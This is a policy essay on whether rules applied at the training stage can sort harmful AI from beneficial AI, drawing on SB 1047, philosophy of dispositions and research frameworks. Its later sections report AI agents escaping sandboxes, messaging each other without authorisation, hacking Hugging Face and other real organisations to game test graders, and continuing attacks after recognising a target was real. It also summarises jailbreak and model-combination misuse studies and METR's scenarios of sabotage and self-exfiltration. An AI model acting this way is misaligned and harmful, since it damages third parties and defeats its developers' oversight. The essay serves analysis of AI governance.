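# Can a rule on AI training tell beneficial systems from harmful ones?

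## The argument, and the stages at which a rule can apply

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can apply at different stages of a system's life. Training-stage rules apply before the company that built a model makes it available to anyone outside. They may cover the start of a training run, how the company conducts it, or the finished but unreleased model. Rules on use apply to a particular application, such as screening job applicants, or to the person or company behind it. A common objection to training-stage rules is that they cannot tell beneficial systems from harmful ones, because harm depends on who later uses a model, for what, and with what tools.

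Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a version of this objection in September 2024, when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill is a useful first example because it contained duties for several stages.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The number of operations is the model's training compute, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The bill's definition of a large computing cluster started at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

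Before such a training run began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and send it to the state's Attorney General. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and when the developer would order a shutdown.

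The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably grave. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the bill addressed marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

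More duties applied after training. Before releasing the model or using it for purposes other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care over safeguards and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for those other purposes.

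Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He argued that it would impose stringent standards on a large model even when the model performed "the most basic functions", while a smaller, specialised model might be equally or more dangerous and escape them. The first error is a false positive, which treats a harmless system as harmful, and the second is a false negative, which treats a harmful system as harmless. But Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and the state later enacted another law on large developers, the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

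According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. One supporter, writing in the newsletter thezvi, replied to Newsom that the bill did not restrict functions, only the release of models that were not safe to release. He and Newsom were describing different parts of the bill. Compute and cost alone decided which models it covered, as Newsom complained, but whether a developer could release a covered model depended on an assessment of its risk.

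### From training run to everyday use

Suppose a company sets out to build a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and go into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the technical stages of building such a model, which often overlap in practice. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal primer, covers the parties a law could address, from chip manufacturers to end users. Together, they show who can act at each point and on what information.

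Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers and filters an immense body of text, images or other data and feeds it to a neural network, a web of simple connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which the training procedure adjusts when the network makes mistakes. The finished weights are in practice the model, since anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer may own or rent. At the start, the developer knows its budget, its data and the compute it plans to use, but has no model to test yet. A rule at this stage can require security measures, a shutdown procedure, a notice to the government or care in choosing data. It can also apply to the company that rents out the chips. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing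 clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to do so.

Pretraining produces a base model, which the developer then refines in post-training. One method, supervised fine-tuning, is further training on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains in capability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Developers typically alternate between refining a model and testing it until it meets their specification. At this stage, there is evidence about the model itself, not just the plan for it. The evidence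 can concern the model's capabilities (what it can do when given a task and suitable means) or its propensities (how it tends to behave when it has several options). A rule can require the developer or an outside body to evaluate either before release, and can require the developer to keep or publish the results.

People seldom use a model on its own. They use a system, in which the developer has combined the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The developer may also add software that lets the model plan ahead and act through other programs. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and tools. The distinction matters for a regulator because two systems built on the same model can have very different affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities their surroundings give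 them to affect the world.

Deployment can begin before release, because the first people to use a system may be the developer's own staff. In that case the developer decides the deployment context: who uses the model, for what tasks, and with which tools and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report* describes public knowledge of internally deployed systems as particularly limited. A rule could require an assessment before internal use begins, restrict the model's permissions, or require incident reports. SB 1047 would have covered much of this internal use, because any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance would have triggered an assessment.

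At release, the developer decides how much to hand over. If it keeps the weights closed, customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can then monitor traffic, close accounts and change the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Researchers and smaller companies benefit a good deal from this, but nobody can recall the copies, and users can more easily remove safeguards and work unmonitored. In either case, the developer has its test results and some idea of the market but doesn't know most of the people who will use the model. A rule could make release conditional on an assessment, as SB 1047 did, or require particular safeguards. For an open model, release is the last point when a duty on the developer can affect every copy.

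Other companies then adapt the model, for example into a customer service chatbot or a programming assistant. Unlike the original developer, these deployers know the model's purpose, the kind of customer it will serve, and the data and tools it will use. Curl and Rozenshtein list incident reporting, liability for injuries and protections for minors among the duties that a law can place on deployers. A company that changes a model heavily enough may itself count as a developer. SB 1047 set this threshold at fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

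The most information exists when a system is in everyday use, but it is spread among many people. A user knows why they typed a request. The deployer sees the request but may not know the reason for it, and may never learn what followed. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, perhaps no one else sees anything. Rules at this stage can prohibit an act, such as posting fake product reviews, or apply existing law on discrimination and consumer protection to acts done with AI.

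Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that, in general, interventions further upstream are blunter. A rule on a deployer or user can prohibit one application and leave the rest alone, whereas a rule on a developer affects everything its customers might do. They add that the more precise rules require somebody to monitor particular uses, which is difficult at scale and may fall to parties without the means or incentive to do it well. They don't recommend a specific policy on this basis.

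### The argument in six steps

Written out as a chain, the objection to training-stage rules runs as follows.

1. Whether a system does harm depends on its deployment context.
2. That context is unknown at the training stage.
3. A rule can only sort systems by what is known when it applies.
4. So a training-stage rule cannot sort beneficial from harmful systems.
5. A rule that cannot sort costs more than it saves.
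6. So regulation should apply to use.

The deployment context in step 1 includes the users, their purposes, the model's tools and permissions, and the defences around it. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a capacity that generates phishing emails and also drafts legitimate marketing copy. On step 2, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying a system before deployment would require foreseeing every tool and setting it might encounter, including tools not yet invented.

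Step 3 is close to a truism, but it matters in particular cases. The letter *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, from the education company deeplearning.ai, describes a developer that wants its model to refuse to write fake reviews. A genuine customer who wants help with a review and a spammer may make the same request, and its writer does not know how the model could tell them apart. If the request is not enough to distinguish them, a regulator examining the model months earlier has even less information.

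Step 5 is about costs. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares the maker of a model to the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody uses it harmfully. He argues that if the law makes the creators of such general tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) likewise expects large companies to cope with complicated rules on development that startups cannot manage, which would leave consumers with fewer products. Matt Perault of the same firm called rules on model development "a tax on math" in an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). He wanted the authorities to pursue harmful uses under consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust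 law, which is step 6.

Someone can accept the early steps and still reach a different conclusion. Jeremie Harris told Canada's Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that no one can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT. He concluded that regulating a general-purpose model use by use is a losing game, and that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself. The Fortune article starts from much the same premise but argues for continuous evaluation of systems in the real world. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), find serious problems with both rules on models and rules on uses, and propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies. Andreessen Horowitz's own later programme, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, begins with punishing harmful uses but also includes a national standard for model transparency. Step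 6 therefore needs the further premise that rules on use would work better than the other options, which steps 1 to 5 do not supply.

Steps 1 and 2 can each be read in a stronger or a weaker way. Step 1 could mean that harm depends entirely on context, or only partly. Step 2 could mean that the developer knows nothing about the context during training, or knows its outline but not the details. Because step 4 uses the word "cannot", it requires the stronger reading of both. The weaker readings would show only that a training-stage rule sorts systems imperfectly, and it would then matter how imperfectly.

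### Three questions about a rule

People debating bills like SB 1047 often conflate three questions: whether a rule can identify harmful models, whether it can reduce harm, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Steps 1 to 4 concern only the first question.

A rule may reduce harm without identifying which models are dangerous. SB 1047's security duties, for instance, applied to every covered model, dangerous or not, and might have made theft of the weights less likely. A regulator might also correctly identify a dangerous model but prevent no harm, because an equally capable one can already be downloaded from another country.

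Cost is a third, separate question, since a rule that prevents some harm may still cost too much money, cause too much delay or reduce competition too much. It also matters who pays. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers first bear the expense of preventing harm and typically pass it on to consumers, whereas under rules that respond to harm, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation. Step 5 goes straight from poor identification to excessive cost, skipping the second question.

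Newsom raises all three within two paragraphs of his message. His complaint about high-risk environments is about identification, his warning of a "false sense of security" is about whether the bill would have protected anyone, and his concern for innovation is about the burden it would have imposed.

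## What makes an AI system harmful

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts some version of step 1, that whether a system does harm depends on its deployment context, but they disagree about to what extent. "Harmful" might describe a model on its own, as "trained on ten trillion words" does, or a relation between the model and its surroundings, as "too wide" does when a sofa won't fit through a doorway. If harmfulness is purely a relation, an inspector who has only the finished model cannot tell whether it is harmful, however good the tests are.

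### Keys and locks

Philosophers have long discussed a general version of this question, about dispositions, which are properties that show only in suitable circumstances. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "capability", "tendency" and "capacity" among the many words for dispositions, which means that much of the vocabulary of AI safety describes dispositions too. For example, a model that can write malicious software has that capability even when nobody is running it.

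A disposition is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing that has it, so that an exact duplicate would have it too, wherever it was. It is extrinsic if two exact duplicates could differ in it because their surroundings differ. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, and one of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. The key loses that power when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed.

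Other philosophers disagree. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects McKitrick's definition, partly because of the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. Park notes that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis also hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes paired dispositions, in which two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response together. On this account, the key still has its disposition to turn locks of a certain shape, even though the door no longer has such a lock.

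A regulator doesn't need to settle this, because both camps accept the same facts about the key. Whether it opens a given front door depends on the door, but a locksmith can work out which shapes of lock it would turn by examining the key alone. Some keys also fit so many locks that it hardly matters which door it is. "Harmful" is like "opens the front door", whereas "can design a working toxin" is like "turns locks of this shape". So step 1 can be right about the word "harmful", and an inspector can still learn a good deal from the model.

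### The phishing email

The best-known case for the relational view is the March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only in a specified context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link or open an attachment. Suppose an attacker looks up an employee's public profile and asks a language model for a short email telling her that a project deadline is today and that she must check a document. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive, personalized messages of this kind. But a real colleague could have sent the same text. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the attacker never has to show the model that page.

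The developer can then train the model to refuse such emails, which would also block marketing messages and ordinary office reminders, or let it write them, including the phishing emails. Both choices lead to errors, because the model doesn't have the information that separates phishing from legitimate email. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses have that information, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them the best defence against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

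They reason similarly about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading framing afterwards. Research they cite found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. On biological weapons, they argue that the relevant information is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping.

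These examples show that a model often cannot tell good requests from bad ones. They do not show that all models are equally dangerous in the same setting, and the essay doesn't claim this. Narayanan and Kapoor want independent testers to give early warning of new offensive capabilities, such as the ability to automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on the target to hiding the traces. Such a warning would be useless if capability made no difference to risk.

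They focus mainly on misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents. They agree that it makes sense to study the models when people rely on flawed legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about elections in most of the models it covered. They also admit two exceptions within misuse. One is sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse such requests. The other is the reproduction of copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

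Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave intimate images made without consent as an example of an exception, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. A model can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Many developers do this, and the essay considers it worthwhile because users lose far less from a ban on nudes than from a ban on emails. The model lacks the information it needs in both cases, but the cases differ in how much harm a false positive does compared with a false negative. A developer can estimate that for a whole category of content without knowing who will ask.

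Engineers of safety-critical systems also tend to treat safety as a relation between a system and its context. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and calls it a property of the whole system, including the people around it. A diagnostic program is safer in a hospital whose doctors can spot its biases. Engineers can name a hazard of a narrow tool, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and try to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. This is much harder for general-purpose AI, because its developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. But Habli also counts the biases and stereotypes in the training data as context, and these are part of the model before anyone uses it.

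The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with a *Jural Networks* post titled "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". He agrees with a number of their points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model itself, while other measures belong with the wider system or the deployment context. He thinks choosing between these approaches takes care, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

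The two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether someone can tell if a model is safe by examining the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether someone can make the world safer by altering the model. A person could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Removing some of a model's capabilities can reduce the number of harmful things it can be used for, even if whoever removes them doesn't know where the model will be used.

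### Capability, propensity and affordance

Separating the causes of a harm helps to show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the model's surroundings. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) start from a system's effects on the world and work backwards. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their three most relevant terms here are capability, propensity and affordance.

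*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition of capability, under which a system can do X if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Sharkey and colleagues further divide capabilities by how much help from the environment they assume. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of tools and opportunities, while contextual capabilities are those it could exhibit with what it currently has. A chatbot saved on a disconnected disk has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual one. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do after obtaining more tools. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the answer if it has a web browser and finds an online calculator.

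Sharkey and colleagues illustrate propensity with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that usually declined to write harmful or discriminatory content. Users could get around the refusals with specially worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, which showed that the model already had the capability to write such content but had a propensity not to.

Affordances are the opportunities that a system's surroundings give it, such as internet access and the number of people it reaches. Filters and other guardrails remove affordances. In this framework, affordances determine which of its absolute capabilities a system can use, and propensities influence which of those it does use. The resulting behaviour affects the world.

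A model that can find and exploit software flaws does nothing while it is in storage. If a company puts it behind a chat window with no connection to other programs, it can write an attack, but a person has to carry it out. If the company adds a command line and internet access, the model can carry out the attack itself. Whether it does so when asked depends on its propensity to refuse, and whether it does so unasked depends on other propensities. The model's absolute capability is the same in all three settings. In the philosophers' terms, absolute capability is intrinsic, while contextual capability is extrinsic because two identical copies of the model can differ in it.

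The boundary between a model and its surroundings is harder to draw when developers add information to a system. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model that cannot mount cyberattacks might gain that ability if its standing instructions included the manual for attack software. The manual would help only a model that can learn from it. Because such additions can create new abilities, Sharkey and colleagues prefer to audit systems rather than models alone, and they recommend a new audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances.

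This makes step 1 more precise. Context selects from what a system can do, but it cannot bring out an ability the system lacks. Harm depends on both ability and context, just as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width, so neither can be singled out as the real source. A regulator can still ask which of the two varies more between the cases it has to sort.

### The same advice for different people

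Even unintended harm can depend on context. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examines this in personal advice. The researchers used Reddit posts to produce general questions about health and money, with no personal details. They produced six for each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home. They then recruited people with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

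Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it could see.

Without a client profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. With a low-vulnerability profile, they scored 5 or 6. With a high-vulnerability profile, the score fell to 3, or somewhat unsafe, for both health and financial advice and for all three models. With a medium-vulnerability profile, scores dropped by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice.

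Real users may explain their situation, so Kempermann and colleagues also collected answers to questions that included one, three or five facts about the client. They chose the facts using either professionals' rankings of what mattered for safe advice or regular chatbot users' rankings of what they would be likely to mention. The two lists overlapped heavily, and the choice between them made no significant difference. For the most vulnerable clients, scores rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating given without considering the client's circumstances.

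No human experts checked the AI judge's ratings, and the researchers warn against relying on the exact numbers. A judge that has just read about someone's debts and illness may also be more likely to flag dangers, and only a comparison with human ratings could show how much of the drop comes from that. Still, the direction of the change was consistent across models and subjects. If this finding holds up, an answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another, as step 1 predicts. The ratings also fell steadily as vulnerability rose, so a developer that knows nothing about any particular user can still expect its advice to be riskiest for people who are poor, ill or isolated, and can test for that.

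### Two models together

The deployment context also includes other models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether someone could use two models together to do harm that neither would do alone. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies but often lacks the skill. They divided the work so that the capable model received only requests that were harmless in themselves, so they didn't need to jailbreak it.

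In one experiment, AI models attempted 300 tasks that each required useful computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the study, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded on 2% of tasks in a single attempt, and on about 3% when the task was divided into parts and it did them all. Together, the two models succeeded on about 43%.

That was the largest gain, and the others varied a lot. Two of the five weaker models already succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own, so it would be hard to call them safe for this purpose. Adding Claude 3 Opus roughly doubled the success rate of one of them but raised the other's only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were artificial, and GPT-4 judged the results instead of a security expert. Jones and colleagues argue that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain jumps as large as the one from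 3% to 43%, which seems reasonable for that pair of models.

The study supports the relational view, because a model's contribution to harm depended on which other models were available. A new release can therefore make an older model more dangerous even if the older one is unchanged, and testing each model separately will miss some of the risk. But the study also counts against the idea that only context matters, because success rates generally rose as either model became more capable. The strong model's tendency to refuse harmful requests gave little protection, since someone could still use its capability by asking only innocent questions. On this evidence, a model's capabilities affect what people can do with it even when it behaves impeccably.

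### Four cases

One way to test how much harm depends on context in a particular case is to keep the model fixed, change its surroundings, and see how much the expected harm changes. Another is to ask whether someone who knew the model's capabilities, but not its users, could already foresee serious harm. On these tests, four kinds of system range from most to least dependent on context.

The email writer is at one end of the range. Fraudsters rely on the same skill as everyone else who uses it, and removing that skill would leave a product that cannot write emails. An inspector who knows that a model writes persuasively still knows almost nothing about who will benefit. Step 1 holds fully here, and the useful defences are at the recipient's end.

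An image generator is a mixed case. The harm of most pictures depends on the caption, the audience and whether the viewer takes the image for a photograph. The harm of an intimate picture depends on consent, which the model cannot check, but a developer can refuse the whole category without losing too many legitimate uses. Sexual images of children are unacceptable whoever the user is and whatever the purpose. Step 1 therefore holds for only some types of content, and the developer can tell which ones. In their own work with other researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor found that open models pose a substantial marginal risk for intimate images made without consent, but a low one for the automated detection of software vulnerabilities. They reached those findings by comparing kinds of misuse, without information on individual users.

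Step 1 also holds partly, though for different reasons, for autonomous agents, which plan and take actions through other software. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing about loss of control over AI, call a system's capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors, and its deployment context, affordances and permissions (what it has authority to do) "extrinsic" factors. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers still understand the intrinsic ones poorly, and they recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The same agent could do far more damage in charge of a power grid than with access to a test folder.

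An agent can do harm without a malicious user. One that tends to exceed its instructions will have that tendency in every deployment, including work for its own developer before release. An agent may also be able to change its surroundings. Stix and colleagues suggest that future systems might manipulate people into granting them more access, which would turn a reachable capability into a contextual one. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, sorts them by capabilities such as running code or changing permissions, so that riskier systems get more scrutiny than others. This sorting doesn't require knowing what each user wants, but it works best once someone has designed the whole system, because many of these capabilities depend on the tools a company attaches.

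A specialised program that could design viruses more dangerous than any in nature would be an extreme case. Context would still matter, because vaccine researchers in a secure laboratory might do good with it, and an attacker would need equipment and practical skill. But the most important factor would be whether access is restricted, which the developer decides. If anyone could download the tool, a very small share of malicious users would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an inspector could judge the tool harmful without knowing who they were.

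Step 1 barely holds for such a tool, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about biological weapons is weaker against it than against a chatbot. The chatbot in their argument cannot refuse the dangerous questions without refusing biology in general, but it may be possible to separate a specialised tool's dangerous function from the rest. Their point that the information was already online was also a judgement about the language models of early 2024. A more capable model could make it false even if laboratories, suppliers and attackers did not change.

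The strong reading of step 1, that harm depends entirely on context, is therefore true only of the email writer. Step 4 depends on it being true of every system a training-stage rule might cover, including those that are dangerous mainly because of their capabilities or tendencies.

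## Harm during training and internal use

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody knows during training the context in which a model will be deployed. This is plausible if deployment means release, because the developer cannot yet observe its customers. But a company can first deploy a model internally, and AI agents can act on the world even during training and testing, before anyone has given them real work. A rule that applies only once the model has an outside user would come too late to prevent harm at these earlier points.

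### Dangers inside the company

In January 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Many companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on tests shortly before release. METR compares these tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, and METR describes three ways this could happen before release.

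One risk during training and internal use is theft of the model's weights, which testing the model's behaviour does little to prevent. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the risks of a public or internal service by switching it off, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), applies this point to models that a company has tested, found dangerous and decided not to release. It cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent.

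Employees might also misuse a powerful model for their own ideological or practical ends, and a test run after internal use has begun cannot prevent this. Finally, an agent might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR suggests that it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training.

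METR considers pre-release tests probably necessary, for example to prevent customers from using a model for cybercrime, but it wants companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It also recommends securing the weights before developing more powerful models, monitoring internal use, and telling the public how the company makes these decisions. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone applies their results, and METR thinks developers of powerful AI should too. But it gave no example of a model that had already harmed outsiders from inside a company, so in early 2025 its argument was mainly a prediction.

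### The attack on Hugging Face

The prediction partly came true in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model called Internal Model 1. OpenAI had begun training this model and several others by reinforcement learning in May and June, and never intended to release them. By July it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their maximum capability.

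The agents were working on separate tasks and should have had no access to the internet. They gained it anyway, set up an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and searched for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, and later updates, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

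No person told the agents to do this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Many agents already had the correct answer but expected the grading program to check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the continued attacks could not have improved their scores. Some agents saw the messages, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and refused to join.

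OpenAI later traced the behaviour to training. In a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training had rewarded some of this. Unauthorised communication had also become more common. One internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. A rule requiring tests before release would not have helped, since OpenAI had no plan to release the model.

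METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what went wrong in May and June is therefore based mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

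OpenAI deactivated Internal Model 1, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The reasons included the attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already called for safeguards during development, as well as before deployment, for models at that level.

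### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

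The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All had received safety training, but Anthropic was testing them without the filters and monitoring it adds for general release. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

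Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, extracted credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get into more of the company's systems. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

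The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the company was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but then decided it was not, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The research model, the newest of the three, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

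Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that Anthropic later halted some training temporarily and reorganised to prevent further breaches. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks in the autumn, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

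### A training run and an internal tool

OpenAI's next incident happened on 20 September, when a research model still in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agent used this access to query a public chatbot. The Greek technology site InfoCom mentions a resulting leak in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). None of these accounts describes a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

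This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that frontier training resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards and no internet access. Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day halt ending on 1 October fits the later date. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Even so, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems in late October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the July attack was one of many cases.

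Problems have also appeared when staff used models for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

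### The developer's own environment

In all these cases, the developer chose the task, tools, permissions and safeguards, sometimes together with a contractor. The deployment context was the developer's own environment, which already existed when a training-stage rule would have applied. An inspector could have examined that environment without predicting anything about future customers, so step 2 is false for this kind of harm.

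The companies were wrong about their own environments. Anthropic thought its test machines were offline, and OpenAI did not know about the flaws that its agents found. But a company can check a connection before a test begins, while it cannot examine a customer who hasn't signed up yet. Unknown flaws are harder to rule out in advance, so monitoring matters more for them. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

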